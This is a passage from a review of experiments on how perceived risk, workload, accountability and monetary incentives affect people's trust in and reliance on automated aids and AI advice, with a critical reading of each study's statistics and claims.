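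The aid gave 14 correct warnings and 6 false alarms in each block, as in the opening example, though these counts may describe only half a block. Events came 29.2 seconds apart on average, so twenty would take less than ten minutes, and blocks of the same length in Sato's thesis contained 28 real faults and 12 false alarms. Both sets of counts give a reliability of 70%.

Participants rated the risk after a five-minute practice, their trust halfway through each block, and their workload at the end of each block. Two people were excluded because of problems with the eye tracker, leaving 19 in each group.

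The threat clearly made the situation seem riskier. On a scale from 5 to 60, perceived risk averaged 44.36 in the group that heard the threat and 30.02 in the group that did not. The Bayes factor for this difference was about 153. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if an effect exists, divided by their probability if it does not. Values above 3 conventionally count as substantial evidence for an effect, values below 1/3 as substantial evidence against it, and values in between as weak evidence.

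The "low-risk" group's average was close to the middle of the scale, so these participants saw some risk in the situation. All participants gave their ratings only once, before the main blocks began, so the ratings cannot show whether the threat still worried them half an hour later, or whether it worried them more when the circle was hard to control.

The main result concerns performance-based trust, which participants rated with five statements on a combined scale from 5 to 60.

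| Group | Light load | Heavy load | Change | Bayes factor for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 45.21 | 48.47 | +3.26 | 1.88 |
| No threat | 46.31 | 42.84 | −3.47 | 0.75 |

Trust rose with workload in the group that faced the threat and fell in the group that did not, but neither change is convincing on its own. The Bayes factor for the rise was 1.88, which is weak evidence, and the one for the fall was 0.75, which slightly favours no change. Both changes were also smaller than one point per statement on a 12-point scale.

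The evidence for an interaction, meaning that load had different effects in the two groups, is stronger, with a Bayes factor of 4.60. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 82%. The evidence for the interaction can be stronger than the evidence for either change because it concerns the difference between the two changes, which is 3.26 + 3.47 = 6.73 points. The generalized eta squared was 0.02, so the interaction accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in scores.

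Neither factor had a clear effect on trust by itself. Averaged over both groups, trust was 45.8 under light load and 45.7 under heavy load, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Trust averaged 46.8 in the group that faced the threat and 44.6 in the other group, but the data favoured no difference by only 1.7 to 1, which is inconclusive.

Some of the paper's conclusions go beyond these results. In their discussion, Sato and colleagues write that the high-risk group trusted the aid more than the low-risk group, but their analysis did not find this overall difference. Their abstract makes the narrower claim that the threat raised trust under heavy load. This claim is based on the 5.63-point gap between the groups (48.47 versus 42.84), the largest in the table. But they report no test of that gap, because their follow-up tests compare light and heavy load within each group.

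Process-based trust followed a similar pattern, but with weaker evidence (a Bayes factor of 2.31 for the interaction), and purpose-based trust showed no clear effects. Sato and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that people base their trust in an unfamiliar aid first on its performance, then on its process, and finally on its purpose. A single session in which two of the three measures gave weak results cannot establish this order.

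The threat did not clearly change how long participants looked at the gauges, how quickly they responded or how many errors they made. Under heavy load, participants made at least one mistake on 26% of real faults, compared with 19% under light load, but the evidence for this difference was weak (a Bayes factor of 1.66). Sato and colleagues report tests for an interaction on eleven measures of workload, trust, gaze, speed and accuracy, and only performance-based trust had a Bayes factor above 3. They had predicted an interaction in trust, so they did not simply pick out the strongest of the eleven results afterwards, but they had not predicted that trust would rise with load.

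Gaze did not change, which the cost model predicts when the threat covers tracking as well as warnings. Penalizing only mishandled warnings would have better tested whether stakes lead people to check.

### What the interaction could mean

Any explanation has to address why participants rated the aid higher even though it performed the same and they watched it for about as long. The reduced-monitoring account would fit the fall in trust in the group without the threat if those participants had looked at the gauges less under heavy load, but the eye-tracking data do not show this. It also does not explain why trust rose in the other group.

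Sato and colleagues suggest that trust is partly an emotional evaluation, which can change without any change in behaviour. People who struggle with the circle and fear having to repeat the session may value whatever help they have. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The questionnaire's wording may be a simpler explanation. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reprints the statements, and all five in the performance group refer to performing well. One reads, "The automated aid's advice reliably helps me perform well." Participants could agree more strongly with this when performing well is both harder and more important, even if they don't think the aid is more accurate. The score would then have measured how much they needed the aid as well as how much they trusted it. Asking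 them to estimate the percentage of warnings that were correct would help separate the two.

It is also doubtful that the heavier load made participants feel busier. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index at 49.8 under light load and 51.7 under heavy load, and the data favoured no difference by about 3.3 to 1. Sato and colleagues say that their manipulation of difficulty failed, and that the extra corrections mostly involved moving the joystick and did not necessarily demand more attention.

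The harder setting did have some effect. Participants who were looking at the gauges were somewhat more likely to return their gaze to the circle in the harder setting (a probability of 0.46) than in the easier one (0.41). Sato and colleagues measured tracking performance but do not report it. In Sato's later thesis, which used the same two settings, the average tracking error rose from 25 in the easier setting to 45 in the harder one, so the circle was almost certainly harder to control in the earlier experiment as well. The experiment crossed a threat with the difficulty of a joystick task, so although the paper's title refers to "high-workload" scenarios, the results provide little evidence about operators who have too much to read, remember or decide.

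In the original data, trust fell as workload increased in the group without the threat and rose in the group with it. Sato, Islam and colleagues reverse this result in their introduction, writing that workload harms performance-based trust only when operators perceive high risk. Readers who know the experiment only from later work may therefore have the result backwards. The error matters because real operators usually do face consequences, and the mistaken version implies that their trust should suffer most when they are busy, the opposite of what the original data imply.

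### Changing which task matters most

A threat may also affect trust by changing which task people think is important. Participants who want to avoid repeating a session have to guess which task the experimenter will judge them on, and the tracking circle in the middle of the screen is an obvious guess. Sato's thesis varied the importance of tracking, but without a threat.

Sato also made the session busier by adding the resource management task, in which two fuel tanks drained continuously and participants used pumps to refill them from other tanks. Eight times per block, a pump failed for ten seconds and participants had to find another route for the fuel. The analysis included 34 of the 40 people recruited. Two were excluded for making too many monitoring errors, three for eye-tracking problems and one for feeling sick.

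Each participant's tracking target was based on their practice score. The target was one standard deviation better than their practice average in the tracking-priority group and one standard deviation worse in the "equal-priority" group. If someone's average error in practice was 35 pixels with a standard deviation of 5, the target would be 30 pixels in the first group and 40 in the second. The name "equal priority" is a little misleading, since these participants were allowed to track less accurately than they had in practice.

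The targets worked imperfectly, since both groups beat them under light load and the tracking-priority group fell well short of them under heavy load. But the targets did change where people looked. The tracking-priority group spent 51% of the time looking at the circle and 10% looking at the gauges, compared with 27% and 14% in the equal-priority group.

This time, participants rated their workload higher under heavy load (77 on average) than under light load (66). Performance-based trust fell in only one of the groups.

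| Group | Light load | Heavy load | Change | Bayes factor for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priority | 45.53 | 40.41 | −5.12 | 16.64 |
| Tracking priority | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under heavy load, trust fell in the equal-priority group and did not change in the group that put tracking first. Sato had predicted the opposite because, if heavy load lowers trust by leading people to put tracking first, telling them to give the tasks equal weight should prevent the fall. The evidence for this difference between the groups was substantial but not overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of 3.46.

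The pattern does not fit well with the idea that people trust an aid less because they look at it less. The tracking-priority group looked at the gauges considerably less than the equal-priority group, but average trust was almost the same in both, at 42.8 and 43.0. Heavy load also reduced the share of time spent looking at the gauges, from 13% to 11%, and the reduction did not clearly differ between groups. Sato, Islam and colleagues, who published the thesis as a paper, suggest that putting tracking first left people with too little attention to learn about the aid under either load. That could explain why the tracking-priority group's trust ratings did not change with load, but the eye-tracking data give it little support.

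The result also depended on the questionnaire. Process-based trust fell under heavy load, with no clear difference between the groups. The same participants also completed Jian and colleagues' older scale after the same blocks, and those scores showed no clear effect of load or priority.

The thesis supports part of the earlier experiment's results. When nothing was at stake and participants were not told to put tracking first, harder tracking lowered trust, as it had for Karpinsky and colleagues. The small fall in trust in Sato and colleagues' group without the threat is in the same direction. No comparable finding supports the rise in trust under threat. Sato, Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary perceived risk, and suggest that higher risk might strengthen the effects of load and priority. Adding a threat to their three-task session would test this and would also remedy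 the earlier experiment's problem with workload.

### Newer experiments on errors and workload

More recent experiments have varied either the aid's errors or the operator's workload, but they did not vary workload and a penalty for poor performance together. In one of them, *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking* (Sato, Jackson and Yamani, 2024), the same group found that more frequent interruptions affected response time but not trust.

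Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, also used the task battery, testing 17 military aviators over four trials with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The automation could take over four of the subtasks rather than just give information. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. When prompted to switch it on, they were more likely to do so if their workload was higher, which fits the effort-saving account. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between trust and use.

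Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. In many tasks a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss because it demands a response, so Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable. Both then lowered trust by similar amounts, but participants complied more with an aid prone to misses and relied more on one prone to false alarms.

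So the difference between compliance and reliance doesn't seem to arise merely because people notice one kind of error more. It also doesn't require a difference in trust, since two operators could give an aid the same trust score while one ignored its alarms and the other kept checking when no alarm sounded.

*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani's presentation on this experiment, reports that one version of the aid was perfect and three were right 70% of the time. Trust grew during the session only with the perfect version. As in Chancey and Handley's experiment, trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

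This agreement complicates the vulnerability argument. The drone experiment varied the aid's reliability and errors, not what participants stood to lose, and trust still helped explain compliance. Perhaps a simulated collision is unpleasant enough to make people feel vulnerable. Or trust may influence compliance even when little is at stake, and a threat may merely strengthen the link. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to add a real penalty to the drone task for half the participants and compare the link's strength in the two groups.

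Operators often supervise more than one automated system, and their trust in one can affect their trust in another. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. When operators use several aids, a fall in their reported trust in one aid after a change in stakes or workload could therefore be a reaction to another aid.

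Yamani also describes error rates of around 30% as unrealistically high. Sato and colleagues' participants had many chances to discover that their aid made errors, whereas operators of a highly reliable system may go long periods without seeing it fail. The group's next experiment therefore uses a highly reliable system, which participants monitor while entering data. The researchers measure participants' workload and readiness to intervene.

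## Experiments that pay people, fine them or hold them to account

Threatening volunteers with a longer session made the flight simulator seem riskier but hardly changed their behavior. Other experiments tied consequences more closely to decisions by asking participants to justify their performance, or by paying and fining them based on it. Most of the aids in these experiments proposed an answer, so the results apply more to decision automation than to aids that only provide information. Few of these experiments measured trust.

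### Having to justify a decision

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people make fewer errors of two kinds when they are accountable, meaning that they expect to explain or defend their performance to someone else. A commission error is following an aid's wrong instruction despite contrary information, which is a form of overreliance. An omission error is missing a problem that the aid failed to announce.

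Both errors are common when people don't have to justify what they do. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map could not. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.4 of the unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

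These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect.

In the 2000 study, participants made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check the aid against the gauges. Accountability for something else, such as steady tracking, would not, and might even draw their attention away from this check.

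Telling professionals that they are accountable may have little effect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated airliners in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and they could not assign pilots to feel accountable, so careful pilots may have been more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

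Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but only among students who were not held accountable. Accountable students may have followed the aid less or searched the scene more carefully before deciding, but it is impossible to tell which from error counts alone.

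### Putting a price on errors

By using money, an experimenter can set the exact cost of an error. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) gave a counting task to 16 people aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74, and varied the costs of errors and of checks. Participants could accept an imperfect aid's answer or count for themselves. They accepted the aid's answer less often when errors were more expensive, as the cost model predicts. But overall, they counted for themselves more often than the costs justified.

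The abstract also reports that participants accepted the aid's answer more often when checking cost less. Both the cost model and common sense would predict the opposite, so this may be a wording error. The older participants adjusted less to the changing costs, perhaps because they found it harder to keep track of them, and a penalty can only affect people who have it in mind when they decide.

Wiczorek and Manzey gave all participants the same payoffs but varied the share of correct alarms between groups (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Their experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to a given set of payoffs, not about the effect of raising the stakes. The 56 participants ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an automatic system inspected containers and showed a red light for a faulty one. Participants could not check the contents themselves. A correct response to a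 container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a correct order earned 1.5. Points counted towards a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic €7.

Because a needless repair lost as many points as a missed fault, the best strategy was to respond to every alarm if more than half were right and to none if fewer than half were. Participants in the 70% and 90% groups came close to this, responding to over 90% of alarms. Those in the other groups responded to roughly the share of alarms that they believed to be right, which is called probability matching. If 30% of alarms are right, responding to a random 30% of them earns an average of 0.32 points per alarm, compared with 0.8 for ignoring them all.

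The trust ratings in this experiment help explain why trust did not account for the responses. Trust in the alarms was lowest in the 50% group and higher in the groups on either side. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is quite predictable, and the sensible response is to ignore it. Participants could therefore report fairly high trust in one group while ignoring the alarms, and in another while obeying them.

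### A bigger bonus and a more dangerous disease

Neither of these experiments raised the stakes and also measured trust. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) did both, and found that people facing higher stakes were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

Participants recruited online diagnosed "Blockies", invented creatures made of eight blocks, from pictures presented as X-rays. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Each participant judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again in a different order with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 (70%). This was decision automation, because the diagnosis was the decision participants had to make.

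Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed 52, after dropping seven for low engagement and one for corrupted data. The two groups differed in several ways.

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 24 | 28 |
| Bonus at risk | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the reductions stopped | 60% | 75% |
| Disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |

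The bonus rules were a deception, and everyone received £4.50 in the end.

Johnson expected the raised stakes to make people slower, more accurate, less trusting and less prone to overreliance. As predicted, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when they had the AI's help, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). Accuracy and trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, and the median trust rating was 3.38 in both. Contrary to the prediction, overreliance was higher under raised stakes (r = 0.27, where 0 means no difference).

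The overreliance score was the share of the AI's 12 errors on which the participant was also wrong, so it includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. A stricter measure counts only the X-rays that the participant had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI got wrong. On these, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under raised stakes. This difference just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .054), but its effect size was 0.27, the same as for the overreliance score. The two results are about equally strong, even though they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

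Under low stakes, each extra standard deviation of decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong by 3.09. Raised stakes changed that multiplier by a factor of 0.32, bringing it to about 1. Taking longer was therefore associated with resisting wrong advice under low stakes and made practically no difference under raised stakes. These estimates don't support Johnson's further claim that participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer. Johnson also did not control how long people took, and they presumably spent longest on the X-rays they found hardest.

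It is also hard to tell which consequence was responsible, or whether participants felt it. When Johnson asked how important the task was, the median answer was 5 out of 5 in both groups. Either the story about a deadly disease didn't make the task seem more important, or it did and the ratings couldn't show it because the scale stopped at 5.

The accuracy target is a more serious problem because it rose together with the bonus. To earn the full bonus, a participant who accepted all 28 of the AI's correct diagnoses also had to catch two of its 12 errors in the low-stakes group and eight in the raised-stakes group. Accepting every diagnosis gave an accuracy of 70%, which would have earned about £1.00 in the low-stakes group, if the bonus shrank evenly to zero, and nothing in the raised-stakes group. In theory, the raised-stakes group therefore had much more reason to question the AI. But a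 target that seems out of reach may also make people doubt their own judgement, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of having more to lose.

The bonus also depended on accuracy across the whole task, not on each decision. With the same even reductions, one more error cost about 75 pence in the raised-stakes group, but only if the participant's accuracy was between 75% and 90%. Participants below that range had no bonus left to lose. As far as the description of the design shows, participants received no running score to tell them where they stood.

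Two of the theoretical accounts could explain why people depended on the AI more without trusting it more. One is that when errors matter more, people follow an AI more because they think it is more accurate than they are, and the other is that they do so to share the blame. Johnson favours something like the second, suggesting that participants who could not verify their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. Both accounts also predict that people will accept more of the AI's correct advice. The median share of correct advice that people accepted after first being wrong rose from 61% to 67%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .51).

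### The option of saying "I don't know"

In most experiments on advice, participants who doubt the aid must still give an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that a particular language model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was almost always a mistake, although participants did not know that.

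The first two experiments, with 314 and 310 people, had no stakes. Participants without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank on 36% and 44% of questions, compared with 6% and 3% among those who could ask the AI.

The other three experiments added money for half the participants. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. These sums are small, but the basic payment was only 30 pence. The second of the three experiments strengthened the incentive without changing the amounts. Marcoccia and colleagues worried that people had forgotten the payment rule after reading it once at the start, so they repeated it beside every question. They also stopped asking for confidence ratings, because the ratings might have encouraged guessing. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

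| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know": no stakes → stakes | Correct: no stakes → stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule given once (812 people) | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Rule at every question (843) | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Rule at every question (853) | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| | Automatic | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

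Stakes made people ask the AI less. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six when participants read the rule once, and from 5.27 to 4.53 when they saw it at every question. Accuracy rose in all three experiments among people with access to AI. The last experiment is the most useful for explaining why, because nobody could avoid the advice by not asking for it. Since accuracy still rose, some people must have read the advice and rejected it. (One sentence in the paper attributes these gains to participants without AI, but the figures show the reverse.)

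The effect on "I don't know" answers was weaker. When participants read the rule only once, stakes did not significantly increase these answers, with or without AI. With the reminder, stakes increased them by about six percentage points among people who had AI, in both experiments. This is consistent with the idea that a penalty works only when people have it in mind. But the reminder may not explain the difference, because the researchers removed the confidence ratings when they added it, and the comparison is between different groups of people.

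Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people answered "I don't know". They found no sign of this interaction in any of the three experiments. Having AI greatly reduced these answers, and stakes slightly increased them.

Even with the reminder, most people with AI would have done better to decline every question and break even. People with AI on request got 16% of answers right, declined 8% and so got about 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

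The confidence ratings may explain why the penalty did so little to stop this. When the gain and the loss are equal, answering earns money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that recorded confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, although they were right only 17% of the time. If we read that rating as a probability, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents by answering each question. Raising both amounts equally would leave the break-even point at 50%, so someone who remained 73.5% sure would still have reason to answer.

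These experiments and Johnson's suggest opposite effects of stakes on overreliance. Marcoccia and colleagues have much more data, from about 2,500 people in the three experiments on stakes, and the effect went in the same direction each time. The money at stake also depended on each answer, which makes the consequence easier to connect with the decision. However, their AI was almost never right, so any tendency to ignore its advice improved accuracy. If the advice had been good, the same tendency would have reduced accuracy. They didn't measure trust, so stakes may still have lowered trust in the AI.

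### Paying people to decide for themselves

A fine makes errors more expensive. An employer could instead pay people for the effort of thinking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model of someone who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A perfectly rational person with full information accepts the answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

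The reward plus the penalty is what a person gains by being right instead of wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, an error has no penalty, and the effort of solving the problem feels as bad as losing 1 penny. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time. Adding a 6-pence fine for errors halves the term to about 8 points, and the same person should now solve the problem. In this model, higher stakes therefore reduce dependence on the AI only among people who are more accurate than it is, because everyone else should accept its answer whatever the stakes.

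A bonus for solving problems without advice can make up for the effort instead. The right amount is the value of the effort divided by the person's chance of success, which here is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 pence. If the bonus is larger, people start to reject advice they should take.

Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people, split evenly into three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's label and its level of confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the picture themselves. In the baseline group, every correct answer earned 6 pence. In the other two groups, a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus a bonus if the participant had chosen to classify the picture. The "static" group's bonus was 3 pence on any picture, while the "dynamic" group's was 6 pence but applied only to pictures on which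 the AI had low confidence. Earnings were capped at £1.80 in every group, so the experiment compares ways of dividing the same sum rather than larger and smaller stakes.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to classify but gave the AI's label | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

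Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but this exaggerates how much less people depended on the AI. Participants saw the AI's label before choosing to classify a picture themselves, and some then entered that label just to collect the bonus, as participants said in their comments. The acceptance rate therefore reflected which option paid more. A matching label doesn't prove that someone copied it, since a person who examined the picture honestly could reach the same answer.

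The effect on accuracy is much less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the static bonus harmed performance and the dynamic one improved it, but accuracy under each bonus differed from the baseline by only one percentage point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size gives a t statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports values of 5 and 6. Researchers usually look for at least 2. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose scores they considered more precise, and the calculation seems to have counted these weights as additional participants. The drop in direct acceptance is so large that this problem does not cast doubt on it.

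The largest gain in accuracy was on pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, as the researchers had hoped. The dynamic group was right on 57% of these and the baseline group on 50%. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is also too small to be confident about with groups of this size.

Participants offered the dynamic bonus also reported a higher cognitive load on the NASA Task Load Index than the baseline group, and this accounted for about a quarter of the reduction in the number of pictures they completed. A payment scheme intended to change the stakes can therefore also change workload.

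All three groups had the same five-minute limit, so the experiment does not show how time pressure alone affects people. But the limit changed what the payments rewarded, because participants had an average of ten seconds for each of the 30 pictures, and anyone who spent 20 seconds on one might have had to skip another.

### What each payment rule asks for

Bonuses for accuracy, bonuses for speed and penalties for error can favour different strategies, but researchers often describe them all as ways to "motivate" participants, as though they were interchangeable. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes 5 seconds, while checking and correcting it takes 15 seconds in total and raises accuracy to 95%. Checking is the better strategy under a bonus for accuracy alone, but not under a bonus for speed alone.

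| Payment rule | Accept everything | Check everything |
|---|---|---|
| £3 times the share correct out of 20 answers, with no time limit | £2.40 | £2.85 |
| 6 pence per correct answer in five minutes | £2.88 | £1.14 |
| The same, minus 20 pence per error | £0.48 | £0.94 |

The first rule pays a bonus for accuracy, so participants earn more by checking. The second also seems to reward accuracy, but it mostly rewards speed. A participant who accepts everything gets through 60 answers and is right 48 times, while one who checks gets through 20 and is right 19 times. Under the third rule, participants again earn more by checking, because those who accept everything are fined for 12 errors. These incentives don't depend on trust, so higher acceptance under the second rule would not show that participants trusted the aid more.

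When people are free not to answer, a fine also affects whether they should. They should answer only if their chance of being right exceeds the fine divided by the sum of the fine and the reward. Under Marcoccia and colleagues' rule, that threshold is 50%. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) quotes a scheme that paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. If people could decline to answer under that scheme, anyone with more than a 29% chance of being right would still gain, on average, by guessing. This calculation treats a cent lost as equal to a cent gained, but people tend to feel losses more strongly, which would make them somewhat more cautious.

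Another scheme that Kaur and colleagues quote paid a $5 bonus to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%. With a cut-off like this, participants who are sure of passing or failing have no financial reason to check the next answer. Only those near the cut-off do, and they have to guess whether they are near it.

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which paid online workers made decisions with AI. Their counts suggest that it would be difficult to combine such studies to estimate the effect of stakes.

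| What the studies reported | Number out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Basic pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| A purpose for the incentive | 36 |
| Any discussion of its effect on the results | 12 |
| How they explained it to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount of a bonus. Some bonuses depended on performance, some on finishing a survey, and some partly on luck, such as when the experimenter picked one answer at random and paid for it if it was correct. Two studies can both report "a performance bonus" even if one rewarded checking and the other rewarded speed.

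Only a few of the 97 studies deliberately varied the incentive, and their results disagree. One found that rewards affected overreliance. Another found that the amount at stake did not affect laypeople's trust in a model within the limited range it tested. The two studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so both findings could be correct.

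## Experiments with imagined or simulated danger

Some researchers have studied danger instead of lost time and money, asking volunteers to imagine it or presenting it through a virtual-reality headset or driving simulator. Their results conflict. The experiments rarely varied danger alone, and they differed in what participants could rely on if they doubted the aid.

### Choosing a route for a convoy

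In a computer task called Convoy Leader, participants choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map shows the sites of past roadside bombs and the areas where insurgents are active. A human adviser recommends a different route from the one that looks safest on the map. The map is information automation because it displays evidence about the routes without recommending one.

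Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 people three versions of this task, in which the potential for attack along the routes was low, moderate or high. Participants followed the human adviser less in the high-risk version, which Lyons and Stokes took to suggest that they depended more on the map. But participants' stated intentions to rely on the adviser and on the automation did not differ.

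Hoff and Bashir saw this result as evidence that people generally lean towards automation when they face risk. Hoesterey and Onnasch objected that the human adviser gave no reasons for his recommendation. In the high-risk version, his route also always conflicted with the map's record of past attacks, which was the only other information participants had. Participants may have rejected his advice because it was unexplained and looked wrong, regardless of whether they generally preferred automation.

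This could happen without any change in trust. Suppose the adviser's recommendation alone makes a participant 70% sure that the recommended route is the safer of two, which is odds of about 2.3 to 1. If the map shows a few more attacks on that route, and this favours the other route by 2 to 1, the participant should still narrowly prefer the recommended route. If the map shows many more attacks, and this favours the other route by 5 to 1, the participant should choose the other route. An experimenter could avoid this problem by keeping the map the same and making an attack more harmful, for example by putting more people in the convoy.

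Perkins and colleagues (2010) had participants plan routes with the help of decision automation, using a cover story that described driving hazards along the way. Participants relied on the automation less when the hazards were greater.

This result is compatible with Lyons and Stokes's. Danger could make people favour whichever source they can check. In Convoy Leader that was the map, because the alternative was advice from a man who would not explain himself. In the other experiment it was participants' own planning, since people who doubt a proposed route can presumably plan one themselves. Neither experiment can confirm this explanation, because neither measured trust in the automation or varied how easily participants could check each source.

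### Perceived danger and trust in the convoy task

Pearson and colleagues did measure trust. They gave the convoy task to 126 undergraduates, who took part online for course credit and chose a route only once. The students saw the map and a 30-second video in which an intelligence officer described a different route. After choosing, they rated their trust in each source, completed the NASA Task Load Index to measure workload, and answered one question about how risky the situation was.

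Pearson and colleagues did not vary risk or workload, although they draw conclusions about situations with more of either. Every student faced the same decision, and the three randomly formed groups differed only in whether they saw the map first, the video first or both together. The results therefore compare students by how risky and how demanding they found the same task.

The table gives the relations in standard deviations. For example, students who rated the risk one standard deviation higher than others trusted the officer 0.23 standard deviations more, after allowing for the other two ratings.

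| Students who reported more | Trust in the map | Trust in the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | No clear relation | +0.23 |
| Workload | −0.25 | No clear relation |
| General trust in people | +0.33 | +0.50 |

Students who saw more danger trusted the officer more and the map no less, whereas Lyons and Stokes's participants followed the human adviser less when the danger was greater. The results may differ because the first finding concerns attitudes and the second behaviour. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, an earlier account of the student experiment, Pearson, Welk and colleagues also report which routes the students chose. Slightly more followed the officer than the map, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and choices did not differ clearly with perceived risk or workload.

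Trust in the officer could also have raised perceived risk, rather than the other way around, because students who believed the officer had reason to think the route that looked safest on the map was dangerous. Students also gave their ratings after choosing a route, and may have adjusted their opinion of each source to fit that choice.

The evidence linking workload to trust in the map is fairly weak. Workload accounted for only about 6% of the differences in trust, and the students' answers to the workload questions were not very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally falls between 0 and 1, was 0.49, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Pearson and colleagues attribute the low value to items such as physical demand, which makes little sense for a task done with a mouse.

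A student who could not decide between two conflicting sources might also report frustration and poor performance, and trust the map less, without having been busy. Pearson and colleagues suggest instead that students with a higher workload had less attention left to judge whether the map was trustworthy.

The effect of a cover story depends on the participants. *Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students, whose average age was 19, with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers rated their workload at 32 on average and the students at 46. A larger share of soldiers than students chose the third route, which neither the map nor the officer recommended. The soldiers' experience may have given them their own reasons for choosing it.

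The soldiers also reported less risk than the students, with an average of 3.14 compared with 4.52. The students' figure is doubtful, because Pearson and colleagues list the same mean and standard deviation for the students' general trust in people, so one row may be mislabelled. If the difference is real, the soldiers, who knew more about such danger, may have recognised the story as an exercise or judged that they could handle it.

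### A ramp 70 metres above the ground

Hoesterey and Onnasch wanted participants to experience a threat to their own bodies rather than read about a threat to someone else's. They built a virtual-reality task in which people work at different heights and can fall if they make a mistake. They validated the method in *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (2021), finding medium to large differences between heights in both the risk participants reported and objective measures.

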